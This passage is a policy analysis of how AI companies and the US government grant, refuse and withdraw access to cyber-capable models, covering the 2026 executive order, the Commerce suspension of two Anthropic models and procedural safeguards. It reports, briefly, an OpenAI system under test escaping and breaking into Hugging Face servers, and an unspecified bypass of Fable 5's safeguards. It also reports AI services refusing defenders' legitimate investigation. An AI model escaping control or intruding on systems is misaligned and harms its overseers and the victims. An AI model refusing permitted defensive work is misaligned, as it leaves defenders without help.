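The Fairwind Program followed on September 2, with a newer model and more than 650 partners. Flynn's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (2026) explains that the program gives priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure (including health care), and makers of widely used technology. Only partners' internal security teams may use the model. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, the company also checks each applicant's security history and record of ethical conduct.

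Applicants have to go through their Google Cloud account team. Google promises to answer "eligible partners" as soon as it can, so an applicant it considers ineligible might never hear back. It publishes nothing about giving reasons, hearing appeals or withdrawing access. The hospital maintainer would have one easy alternative, since any Google Cloud customer can use CodeMender, Google's tool for finding and fixing flaws, with publicly available models.

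### The three programmes compared

The table covers only what the companies publish. Any of them may do more in practice, but applicants cannot rely on safeguards that a company has not promised.

| Safeguard | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Detailed evidence for Red Team Access; general grounds for refusal | General factors; detailed account security rules for individuals | Priority groups, background checks and conditions of use |
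| Time limit for a decision | Targets of two days (Defense) and two weeks (Red Team); none for Specialized | None published | "As soon as we can", for eligible partners |
| Reasons for refusal | None promised | Support will not give details of the checks | None published |
| Chance to respond | New application after seven days | Another attempt, if the process offers one | None published |
| Appeal to someone else | None published | Support cannot override a decision | None published |
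| Independent review | None published; the US government helps to review the top tier | None published | None published |
| Notice before withdrawal | None promised | None promised | None published |
| Publication of refusal and reversal rates | None on the programme page | None on the programme pages | None on the programme page |

All three companies focus mostly on deciding whom to admit. Anthropic comes closest to a fair procedure, because an applicant can at least prepare the right evidence and knows roughly when to expect an answer. None of the programme pages lists a faster deadline for a defender under attack. A two-day target is normally quick, but the agents in the PaperCut attacks made their first break-in within four hours.

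### The executive order of June 2, 2026

The US government joined these decisions on the day that Anthropic expanded Glasswing, through an executive order titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order gave officials 60 days to create a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities. A model that passes a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting the director of CISA, the national cyber director and others.

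Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. They can also choose those partners together with the government. Both steps are voluntary, and the order states that this part does not authorise any compulsory licence or permit for releasing a model. But the same month, the government used a different power, export control, to make Anthropic suspend two models.

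The order contains almost no safeguards for those who hope to become partners. It names two aims, secure innovation and the protection of critical infrastructure, but sets no criteria or time limit for choosing partners and no duty to explain a refusal. Under its last section, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. Such clauses are standard in executive orders and don't take away rights under other laws, but as the due process cases showed, a new applicant may have few of those rights.

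The 30-day period was a compromise. President Trump was due to sign an earlier draft on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand. According to BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, that draft gave the government up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR, called the change to 30 days a minor win for the industry and thought the rest of the order was largely unchanged.

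The difference matters if rivals catch up on the same date whether or not the developer waits for the government. In the earlier example, a gatekeeper had 107 days to decide when the lead over open-weight models was 180 days, and 20 days when the lead was 93. A 30-day government review would reduce the 107 days to 77, but would overrun the 20 by ten days. A 90-day review would leave only 17 days even with the longer lead, while a 14-day review would fit within either period. The government can use its early access to repair its own systems, but a hospital outside government gets nothing from the model until the review ends.

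The order directed CISA to help agencies, local authorities and small operators, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get security tools, including covered models "where appropriate". The hospital maintainer writes software for such operators but isn't one, so it is unclear whether the maintainer would qualify for this help.

### A framework with no public text

Officials finished the framework on time. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reports that the White House announced its completion on August 3 without releasing the document. The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* adds that the government and the companies still had to agree on which measures would apply, how to disclose results, and when the scheme would start.

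Little has emerged about how the framework has worked since. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in late August the NSA's deputy director would not name the companies taking part. The text was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). At the end of that month, six AI companies signed a separate voluntary accord with the President, but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight rather than how companies treat applicants. The government's role in Anthropic's Specialized Access reviews may be part of the framework, though Anthropic doesn't describe it that way.

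Keeping the tests secret is reasonable, because a list of what the NSA considers dangerous could guide attackers, and a developer could train a model to score just below a known threshold. The reason for keeping the rest of the framework secret is less clear. The government could publish who chooses trusted partners, on what grounds and how quickly, just as the court in the Ralls case expected it to separate unclassified evidence from classified. Supporters of the framework argue that a voluntary scheme today is better than a compulsory one years from now. They have a point, since major US rules have taken about four years on average, but publishing the procedures for choosing partners would not have taken years.

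The order also set up Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities found with AI, which began work in July. It is in the Treasury Department and has support from CISA and the Pentagon, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. It collects reports of flaws, has them verified, decides which are most urgent, and coordinates patches, so that several organisations don't waste time scanning the same program.

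Gold Eagle therefore has to decide who hears about an unpatched flaw, such as one in hospital software, and when. In its announcement, the White House (2026) promised useful information for defenders in government and industry but gave no rule for choosing who gets it first. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* notes that the participating open-source organisations and infrastructure companies were not named. Linux distributors, by contrast, can read the membership rules for getting early warnings.

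### CISA's nine-week wait

CISA did not get full access to Mythos Preview until about June 10, roughly nine weeks after Anthropic announced the model, although Anthropic had briefed the agency on the model's capabilities. Axios reported that the NSA was already using the model by April 19, and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre was reportedly testing it too. When the President signed an order giving CISA a part in designing the new framework, the agency still did not have full access to Mythos Preview, the best-known model the framework was meant to cover.

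Nobody has publicly established what held up CISA's access to Mythos. One possible cause is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which the department had labelled a "supply chain risk". But the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, used the model, so the label cannot have been an absolute barrier. Another possible cause is CISA's own weakness after losing more than a third of its workforce. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) traces the cuts partly to the President's anger at a former director who had vouched for the 2020 election. However, *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reports that it was unclear whether the turmoil had slowed CISA's efforts to get the model, and that CISA and Anthropic declined to comment.

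The best-supported explanation is that the White House had not settled who should use the model and for what. In April the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was among the officials still negotiating access for civilian agencies. In June, Washington Technology's *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (2026) described recent talks about having CISA scan other agencies' networks, while those agencies' technology chiefs complained that Cairncross's office told them little. *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that CISA had no clear guidance from the White House even after it got the model. Most of this comes from anonymous officials, but the accounts agree.

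The delay probably did some harm. An anonymous source told CPO Magazine that a CISA team had used Mythos to scan government software and had already found a "large number" of vulnerabilities. Those flaws were presumably there in April too. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, cautioned that no tool was "a magic wand", and finding the flaws nine weeks sooner would not have meant that all of them were fixed that much sooner. But hardly anyone could have doubted that CISA was a legitimate defender, so the delay did little to prevent a dangerous party from being admitted, which is the main reason for making an applicant wait.

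### Should companies be free to choose?

CISA's experience supports leaving access decisions to companies, since one company can often act faster than several government offices that have to agree. Anthropic's two-day target is much shorter than the 62 days US export licences took on average in 2025. A company can also see how its customers use a model and cut off a suspicious account within minutes.

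Companies also have reasons for secrecy. If OpenAI told every refused applicant which identity check had failed, impostors would learn how to pass it. This justifies keeping some details of fraud checks secret, but it doesn't justify withholding everything else. Anthropic publishes a long list of acceptable evidence for Red Team Access, and an impostor who reads it still has to obtain a genuine accreditation. Telling a maintainer "we could not confirm that you run this project" reveals almost nothing useful to an attacker.

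Liability is a better argument for company discretion, since the company takes the blame if a customer uses its model to attack a hospital. But the company doesn't bear the harm when it wrongly refuses access, and OpenAI's contract moves part of the cost of misuse to customers. Liability therefore explains why companies want to make the final decision, but it doesn't show that they will decide well.

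Competition gives applicants some protection. The researcher OpenAI turned away was already using Anthropic's programme, and an applicant refused by both could try Google. Competition helps less when all three refuse someone for the same reason, such as the country they work in, or when only one company has a good enough model, as was nearly the case in April.

Critics of private discretion can point to commercial interests. Amazon and Google, both among Glasswing's launch partners, have invested in Anthropic, and those who apply to Google for access go through its sales organisation. This doesn't prove favouritism, since Amazon and Google run software that much of the world depends on. But outsiders cannot rule it out without knowing how many and what kinds of applicants each company refuses, and how often it reverses its decisions.

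Slow or overcautious access can hinder defenders, as it did during the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In July 2026 an OpenAI system under test escaped and broke into the company's servers. *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (Ondrejka, 2026) recounts that commercial AI services blocked the defenders' investigation because it involved real attack commands. The defenders used a Chinese open-weight model instead and got through a log of more than 17,000 events in hours. Ondrejka's company sells AI software to the military and would benefit from looser rules, and he concedes that intruders could steal verified access. But the defenders needed help that day, and approval under a two-day target would have come too late unless they had applied in advance.

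Like an organisation left off the government's list of OpenAI customers in June, one refused Specialized Access might not know whose decision to contest. Anthropic can attribute the refusal to the government's advice, and the government can reply that Anthropic was free to ignore it.

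## What did the June 2026 US order against two Anthropic models show about fast decisions?

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two newest AI models, three days after their launch. Fable 5 was open to the public. Mythos 5 had the same underlying abilities with fewer restrictions, and only selected organisations could use it. Officials feared that people could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use the model for cyberattacks. The department lifted its order 18 days later.

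| Date (Eastern time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic launches Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June 12, about 1 p.m. | Senior officials press Anthropic by phone to take the models down |
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick |
| June 12, about 10 p.m. | Customers lose access |
| June 15 | Anthropic's technical staff meet Commerce officials |
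| June 26 | Lutnick lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | Lutnick lifts the remaining restrictions |
| July 1 | Anthropic makes Fable 5 available again worldwide |

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time of the letter, and Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives the time of the shutdown. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) describes the return of the models.

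### Two accounts of one afternoon

The government and Anthropic disagree about how much warning the company had. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", and offered no details.

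They also disagree about how Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote on X that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way round the safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), Sacks said officials had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

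Politico's reporting, which the newsletter The AI Daily Brief summarises, may explain the difference. In three calls, Amodei asked for more time and information but would not commit to taking the model down. Officials who wanted it offline that day could easily have treated this as a refusal.

The seriousness of the bypass is harder to judge. During the calls, officials cited an NSA review as proof. Anthropic said the bypass was narrow and had exposed only a few minor flaws, which specialists already knew about and other companies' models could also find. Anthropic also complained that it had received only verbal evidence, but in the same statement it said it had seen a demonstration and a report that it believed the order was based on. It therefore probably knew roughly what the complaint was, though perhaps not why the NSA took it so seriously.

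The partner was reportedly Amazon. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. So Amazon had little reason to raise a false alarm, but it could still have been wrong about how dangerous the bypass was. Outsiders cannot tell whether it was, because the NSA has not published its review.

### An export licence for using a model

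Lutnick used an is-informed letter, a private letter in which the Commerce Department tells a company that it needs an export licence for a stated activity. The requirement takes effect at once, without public comment. Commerce has often used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

The order applied "until further notice" and carried the threat of criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. Anthropic needed a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut the models down for everyone.

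Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation covering items that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

Both grounds fit the order imperfectly. Congress required interagency review and public notice for the first. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process. The second ground concerns particular countries, but the order applied equally to a Canadian programmer and a Chinese intelligence officer. The law firm Mayer Brown thought the models' reported abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence,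 but its *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

Lawyers also doubted that using a model remotely counts as an export. A customer abroad sends a question over the internet and receives an answer, while the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on the company's computers. Commerce's export bureau, BIS, had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and those opinions were still on its website. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many members thought the existing law didn't cover it.

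Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also compares access to the model with ordinary software. Under the rules, giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States is not an export, even though an expert might laboriously reconstruct its source code. It is hard to see why answering a foreigner's questions should count as an export when the foreigner never receives the model.

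The government had two possible replies. First, a rival could ask the model an enormous number of questions and train a copy on the answers, a practice called distillation that Anthropic has complained about. Second, some answers might themselves be controlled technology, for example if they contained what someone needs to develop attack software. Rozenshtein considered the second argument and found the government's authority plausible, but he wrote the day before Bloomberg published the letter. As Harvard Law Review notes, the letter imposed a licence requirement on the models themselves and did not mention particular answers.

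### Who lost access and who kept it

Most of Anthropic's customers could switch to its older models, which the order did not cover. Some early members of Project Glasswing also kept access to Mythos Preview, the restricted model from April. Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos told Bloomberg they still had it, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. About 200 organisations had received Mythos Preview, and it was unclear how Anthropic decided which of them could keep it.

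Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, although the agency's own review had helped to justify the order. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* cites two people familiar with the matter, one of whom thought the agency might still be able to use earlier versions. The order did not bar Anthropic from serving American analysts, but Anthropic may have found it hard to run the models without its foreign staff, whom Lutnick did not exempt until June 26.

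The order also affected allied governments. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute lost access to the models while it was testing them. The British government asked the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance".

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost an offer of access to Anthropic's Mythos model. In early June, officials were still negotiating the terms of access, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reports that an ENISA official confirmed the agency did not yet have access. After the order, ENISA learned that it would not get it. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) counts ENISA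 among the existing users whom the order cut off, which seems to be a mistake.

On June 26, Lutnick exempted the organisations on a list attached to a second letter. Bove puts the number at over 100 US companies and federal agencies, and Anthropic described them as organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed blocked. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". GovConWire notes that the department did not explain how it had chosen the organisations. A hospital software company left off the list would therefore not have known what it had to prove to be added.

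### Did the order harm defenders?

CEPA, a think tank, argued that the June 2026 order was meant to stop attackers but ended up hurting defenders. More than 30 people from industry and universities asked the administration to restore access, citing the need to patch vulnerabilities, as Kelley (2026) reports in *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model*.

These statements are much stronger than the public evidence supports. No public account identifies an attack that succeeded, or a flaw that went unfixed, because a defender lost one of the models. Defense One reports only that the change "could disrupt" some of the NSA's work. Mythos 5 had been out for three days, so few teams can have depended on it. Some of them still had Mythos Preview.

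Such harm would be difficult to detect, and security agencies seldom publish their setbacks. The effect on defenders is therefore unknown.

### Legion's lawsuit

The best-documented complaint of harm came from Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that writes software for lawyers. It sued the government in federal court in Washington on June 23. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada, and the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". It asked the court to cancel the order and said it would seek a temporary block in the meantime.

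Legion argued that Lutnick had exceeded his powers under the export-control statute, and that Fable's answers were a kind of information that US sanctions law protects from government restriction. Legion's description of the harm is less convincing. It called Fable 5 "integral to building and operating its platform", according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). But Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable* calculates that the model had been available for a little over three days, and Legion could still use Anthropic's older models.

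The government lifted the restrictions a week after Legion sued, which gave the company what it wanted, and no court appears to have ruled on whether the order was lawful. To continue its lawsuit, Legion would probably have to show a reasonable prospect of losing access again, as Ralls did in the wind-farm case. The export-control statute also exempts Commerce's decisions from the main law used to challenge federal agencies in court, so a customer is left with narrower arguments, such as that an official had no power to act at all.

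Anthropic had a more direct interest in challenging the order but chose to negotiate. It had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, and Bove suggests that an open fight with the administration could have endangered the sale. A company with strong legal objections may still find a lawsuit too risky, so Anthropic's choice to negotiate is not evidence that the order was lawful.

### The order and the safeguards

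Officials spoke to Anthropic before they acted, which Chicago's inspectors were not required to do with the owner of the poultry. The order did badly on most other safeguards, often for reasons unrelated to speed.

| Safeguard | What happened | Did lack of time prevent more? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Anthropic had hours; its customers had none | Partly |
| Reasons | Lutnick cited legal powers but no facts | No; a few unclassified sentences would have taken minutes |
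| Evidence | Officials described it by phone; how much they shared is in dispute | Partly |
| Breadth | All foreign nationals, and in practice everyone | Partly; nobody had a way to sort users |
| Duration | Until further notice | No; an end date takes one line |
| Chance to respond | Calls before the order, meetings from June 15, and a procedure for licence applications | Only before the order |
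| Review | Lutnick reconsidered his own decision | Only on the first day |
| Publication | The government did not publish the order; Bloomberg did on June 16 | No, at least for the unclassified parts |

The clearest failure is that officials gave no reasons for the order. In the SolarWinds emergency, CISA explained in a few lines why agencies had to disconnect the product. In June 2026, officials could have kept the bypass secret and still told Anthropic in writing what kind of risk they had found and what the company had to show before they would lift the order. The four House members asked for these criteria and the name of whoever would decide. They wanted an answer by June 26, and no reply appears to be public.

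The bypass alone also cannot explain how broad the order was. The concern was that ordinary users of Fable 5 could reach abilities that Anthropic reserved for approved users of Mythos 5. Those approved users were supposed to have these abilities, so a fault in Fable's safeguards was no reason to cut them off. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* connects the order with a separate government fear that China could obtain or copy Mythos, and Anthropic had already withdrawn the model from a global telecom company after a dispute over access. That fear might justify removing particular customers, but it hardly explains cutting off the NSA.

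### The arguments for and against the order

If the bypass was as serious as officials believed, they had good reason to hurry. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, and a foreign intelligence service could have used it unnoticed through an ordinary account. Sacks said the administration had acted "reluctantly", after asking the company to fix the problem itself, and wanted Fable 5 available again once the company had done so. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) strongly oppose such controls in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, but they accept that a model with these abilities could give a hostile government a real advantage if its safeguards failed.

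The government can also argue that it corrected its decision quickly. It narrowed the order after 14 days and lifted it after 18, whereas the average export licence took 62 days in 2025 and Kaspersky waited 84 days for a final answer. In return, Anthropic agreed to give federal authorities early versions of its strongest models to test and to assign research teams to the government's security concerns.

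The quick reversal doesn't show who was right about the bypass. Officials may have secured a real fix, or they may have overreacted and accepted promises that let them back down. Axios found it unclear how Anthropic had addressed the original concerns. A short letter explaining what had changed would have helped other developers understand what the government expected of them.

Critics objected most to the secrecy and to the choice of a single company. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* said it was unclear why Commerce had acted only against Anthropic, and noted speculation that the company was a political target. The Pentagon had labeled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly did not plan similar controls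 on other models with comparable abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order.

These facts make it reasonable to suspect retaliation but don't prove it. A White House official told Axios that the two disputes were completely unrelated, and the reported bypass concerned Anthropic's model. OpenAI also faced restrictions that month. It limited a new model to customers the administration had approved, but at the government's request and not under an export order.

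Court rulings on the Pentagon's label don't settle the matter either, because they concerned the Pentagon's decision and not Lutnick's. In August a federal judge in California called the label unlawful retaliation (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). A divided appeals court in Washington later sided with the Pentagon in a related case (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). If Lutnick had published the reasons for his order, outsiders could have checked whether he was treating similar models alike.

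Some critics abroad saw the order as proof that Washington could switch off technology that Europe relied on. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis thought that reading went too far, since the order might reflect a real security concern or a disproportionate response without being aimed at allies. But European defenders lost access to the models whatever the motive, and their governments had no established way to object.

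### Speed and preparation

The case somewhat supports acting first, since Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 within a day of getting permission. But the strength of that argument depends on how long a mistake lasts.

Officials who cannot promise to correct a mistake quickly need to be much surer before they act. Suppose that a proper technical check before the order would have taken two days, and that each day of a mistaken shutdown does as much harm as a day of waiting. If we ignore any lasting damage, a mistaken order that stays in force for 18 days does nine times the harm of waiting. Officials should then act before the check only if the chance of a mistake is below one in nine. If they could correct a mistake within five days, they could accept a chance of up to two in five. These figures are invented, and good evidence that foreign spies were about to use the bypass would make waiting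 far more harmful.

Most of what went wrong after the first evening came from poor preparation. Ten days earlier, the President had ordered officials to design a voluntary system for testing such models, but they had not finished it. Nobody had agreed how serious a bypass had to be before a model came off the market, or what would count as a repair. The government also had no list of organisations that could safely keep access until two weeks after the shutdown, although Anthropic had been vetting defenders since April.

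Anthropic was poorly prepared too. It had acknowledged at the launch that perfect safeguards were probably impossible, and it had tested Fable 5 with the US government for weeks beforehand, so it should have expected that somebody would find a bypass and that officials might be alarmed. But it proposed a common scale for the severity of bypasses and a shared plan for responding to them only after the order. It planned to develop both with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A scale agreed in May might not have ended the argument on June 12, but it would have let the two sides discuss how severe the bypass was, which would have been more useful than arguing about whether the company was taking the problem seriously.

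Anthropic also had no regular way to contest the order, apart from applying for a licence. Its objections reached the people who could act on them because Tom Brown, one of its founders, could meet Lutnick, and Amodei could speak to the President at a summit in France, access that few other companies would have had.

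## Which safeguards can be kept when a decision takes hours, days or weeks?

Most procedural safeguards take little time on the day of a decision. These include giving reasons and setting an end date, both of which were missing from the June order against Anthropic. Slower safeguards can often be carried out before or after an emergency. The times below are estimates that assume someone is on duty to do the work.

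| Safeguard | Time needed | When it can happen | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria set in advance | Weeks, once | Before | They miss applicants nobody thought of, or go out of date |
| Prior vetting of applicants | Two days to two weeks each | Before | It favours known organisations, and an account can change hands afterwards |
| A second official's approval | Under an hour | At the decision | The second official signs everything, or nobody is on call |
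| Written reasons | About an hour | At the decision or within a day | The decider uses stock phrases that fit any case |
| Narrow scope | Minutes, if the technical means exist | At the decision | The company cannot separate one group of users from another |
| Notice | Minutes | Before, or at the same moment if the decider suspects misuse | It warns an intruder, or says too little to act on |
| Chance to respond | Days | Before if the deadline allows, otherwise after | The party cannot rebut evidence it has not seen |
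| Automatic expiry | One line | At the decision | Officials renew out of habit, or a restriction lapses while people still need it |
| Independent review by a fixed date | Days | Usually after | The date passes, or the review ends too late to matter |
| Later publication | Hours of writing, after a delay | After | Nobody gets round to it, or the published text leaves out everything useful |

Approval, reasons, narrow scope, notice and an end date together take perhaps three hours, so a gatekeeper who has to act today can usually keep all of them. Criteria and vetting take weeks, but they don't delay an emergency decision if the gatekeeper has already finished them. A gatekeeper with only hours has to postpone the applicant's chance to respond and the independent review. One with a few days can hear from the applicant first and arrange the review afterwards, and one with several weeks can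 finish both before deciding.

Some of the short times depend on work done beforehand. Anthropic could have limited the June shutdown to foreign users within minutes if it had known which users were foreign.

### Does anyone answer comments afterwards?

A decision-maker who postpones a safeguard may never return to it. The best evidence comes from US agencies that issued rules first and asked for comments later. In a December 2012 audit, GAO examined a random sample of 1,338 final rules that 52 agencies had published from 2003 to 2010. It estimated that agencies had issued about 35 per cent of major rules (those with a large economic effect, such as $100 million a year) and 44 per cent of other rules without first publishing a proposal for comment.

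GAO then looked more closely at 123 major rules that agencies had issued this way, including every one from 2007 to 2010. Agencies had asked for comments on 77 of them, though they did not have to. For 26 of the 77, they had neither responded to the comments nor issued a follow-up rule. One of those 26 defined a "pre-existing condition" under the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, and had drawn 4,627 comments. Agencies therefore asked for comments and gave some kind of answer on 51 of the 123 rules, or about 41 per cent.

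Agencies that didn't respond to comments probably missed chances to improve their rules, because GAO found that agencies that did respond often improved theirs. Some agencies may have responded after GAO finished counting. The rules GAO counted are also old, and the Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that agencies often take comments after publication and issue new rules that respond to them. But a rule still stays in force if the agency ignores the comments, as was true when GAO counted, so the agency has little reason to respond quickly.

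GAO recommended that the White House budget office, OMB, issue guidance encouraging agencies to respond. OMB agrees that agencies should respond but has not committed to issuing guidance, and GAO still lists the recommendation as open. An expiry date would put more pressure on agencies. OMB opposed that idea when the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal advisory body on procedure, was drafting advice on these rules. Goodenough (2024), in *Comment from Government Member Alex Goodenough on Public Engagement in Agency Rulemaking*, called an expiry date unnecessary and asked ACUS to replace "will" with "plans to" in the same item.

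OMB's caution is understandable for a rule that millions of people have planned around, since a lapse could leave them with no rule. An access decision affects fewer people, and the gatekeeper can renew it in minutes, so a lapse is much less of a concern.

A gatekeeper may also have time to consult briefly before deciding. ACUS's *Public Engagement in Agency Rulemaking Under the Good Cause Exemption* mentions targeted outreach and listening sessions as informal methods agencies use when they skip the usual procedure. Before changing its criteria for health care, an AI company could call five makers of hospital software in one afternoon. It would miss a lot, but similar calls might have revealed that the first list of Glasswing partners seemed to include no hospitals.

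### Temporary orders that last for years

US export law has an urgent measure with most of the safeguards in the table. A temporary denial order bars a person or company from trading in US export-controlled goods and technology. According to eCFR's *§ 766.24 Temporary denials*, the Commerce Department's export bureau, BIS, can obtain one without the other side present if it shows that the order is necessary to prevent an imminent violation. The order must define the violation and explain why there was no hearing. It lasts at most 180 days, and Commerce must publish it.

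The target can appeal at any time to an administrative law judge. BIS has seven days to reply, and the judge has 10 working days from the filing to recommend a decision. The Under Secretary of Commerce who heads BIS then has five working days to accept, change or reject the recommendation. The order stays in force during the appeal, which should therefore take about three weeks. That would be quick enough to be useful even if open-weight models were only 93 days behind.

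The procedure has two weaknesses. The head of the agency that asked for the order makes the final decision. The test for an "imminent" violation is also much easier to meet than the one in the coal-mining law, because a violation can count as imminent if it is likely, even if nobody can say when it will happen.

Commerce can also keep an order in force beyond the 180-day limit by renewing it. In March 2008, it issued an order against Mahan Airways, an Iranian airline that had taken three Boeing 747s to Iran without permission. An October 2025 notice in the Federal Register lists more than 30 renewals. In October 2026, more than 18 years after first issuing the order, Commerce extended it for another year, according to ПРАЙМ's *Минторг США продлил экспортные ограничения в отношении Mahan Airway* (2026), a report from a Russian financial news agency.

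These renewals served a purpose, at least in the early years. Mahan kept flying the aircraft after the first order, and in 2010 its chairman told a British court that it had 158,000 forward bookings for them and would rather pay damages than ground them. Commerce also used the renewals to drop parties from the order, including a group of British companies in 2009. By 2025, nobody opposed the renewal. Since August 2023, BIS has been able to request one-year renewals in cases of repeated violations, so Commerce now has to reconsider the Mahan order half as often.

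Mahan is an extreme case, and many denial orders end on time. But the trouble an order causes can outlast it. Hans De Geetere, a Belgian businessman, and his company came under one in August 2022. BIS let it expire the following February but later put them on the Entity List, a separate list of parties subject to export restrictions. In February 2026 De Geetere appealed against the expired order, citing new evidence from the Belgian government. He wanted, among other things, a public statement that the order had been improper.

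Federal Register's *In the Matter of* (2026) records that a gap in funding for the Department of Homeland Security had stopped the judges who hear these appeals from processing the case, because they work for the Coast Guard, which is part of the department. A judge received the case on May 6, twelve weeks after De Geetere had filed it. Once it had staff, the procedure was as fast as promised. The judge took eight days, and the Under Secretary made the final decision on May 26.

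De Geetere lost because the order had expired, which left the judge nothing to confirm, change or cancel. The judge also had no power to correct public records. The twelve-week delay made no difference to De Geetere, who had filed three years after the order ended, but it would have harmed someone whose order was still in force. By contrast, a court allowed Ralls, the wind-farm company, to challenge an expired order because the government might repeat it.

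The travel company Pegas Touristik also failed in its appeal against an order naming Nordwind Airlines. A judge recommended dismissing the appeal, and the Under Secretary accepted the judge's findings (Federal Register, 2023). Two appeals are too few to show how often appeals succeed.

An access programme could copy these deadlines and avoid some of the problems. It could require new evidence and a more senior approver for each renewal, and a final decision by someone outside the team that asked for the restriction. It could also let people contest a suspension after it has ended. A customer whose account was suspended for a week on suspicion of hacking may want the record corrected, because other AI companies might ask about the suspension.

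### A timetable for the hospital request

Suppose attackers start exploiting a flaw in the hospital maintainer's program on a Monday morning, and at nine o'clock the maintainer asks an AI company for help. The illustrative timetable below also covers what the company would do if it refused the maintainer, or if it admitted the maintainer and later suspected misuse.

| Time | Admission | Refusal | Withdrawal for suspected misuse |
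|---|---|---|---|
| Within hours | Two officials approve limited access | The company refuses an account but scans the project's public code | The company suspends the account, keeps its records and telephones the customer |
| Within a day | Written reasons, with the limits and the end date | Written reasons, with the evidence that is missing | Written reasons, with the conditions for getting the account back |
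| Within a week | The maintainer sends more evidence, and a new reviewer widens, keeps or ends the access | The maintainer responds, and a new reviewer decides | The customer responds, and a new reviewer decides |
| Day 30 | Access ends unless the company renews it with fresh reasons | The company reconsiders without a new application | The suspension ends unless the company renews it with fresh reasons |

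In the first column, an official on duty spends an hour or two checking public evidence of who uses the program, how quickly the project has fixed past flaws, and who normally publishes its releases. The official then writes to the security address the project has listed for years to ask whether the request is genuine. If the answer is yes and a second official agrees, the maintainer can have access by early afternoon. The access covers only the hospital program, and the company's monitoring blocks attempts to use it on anything else.

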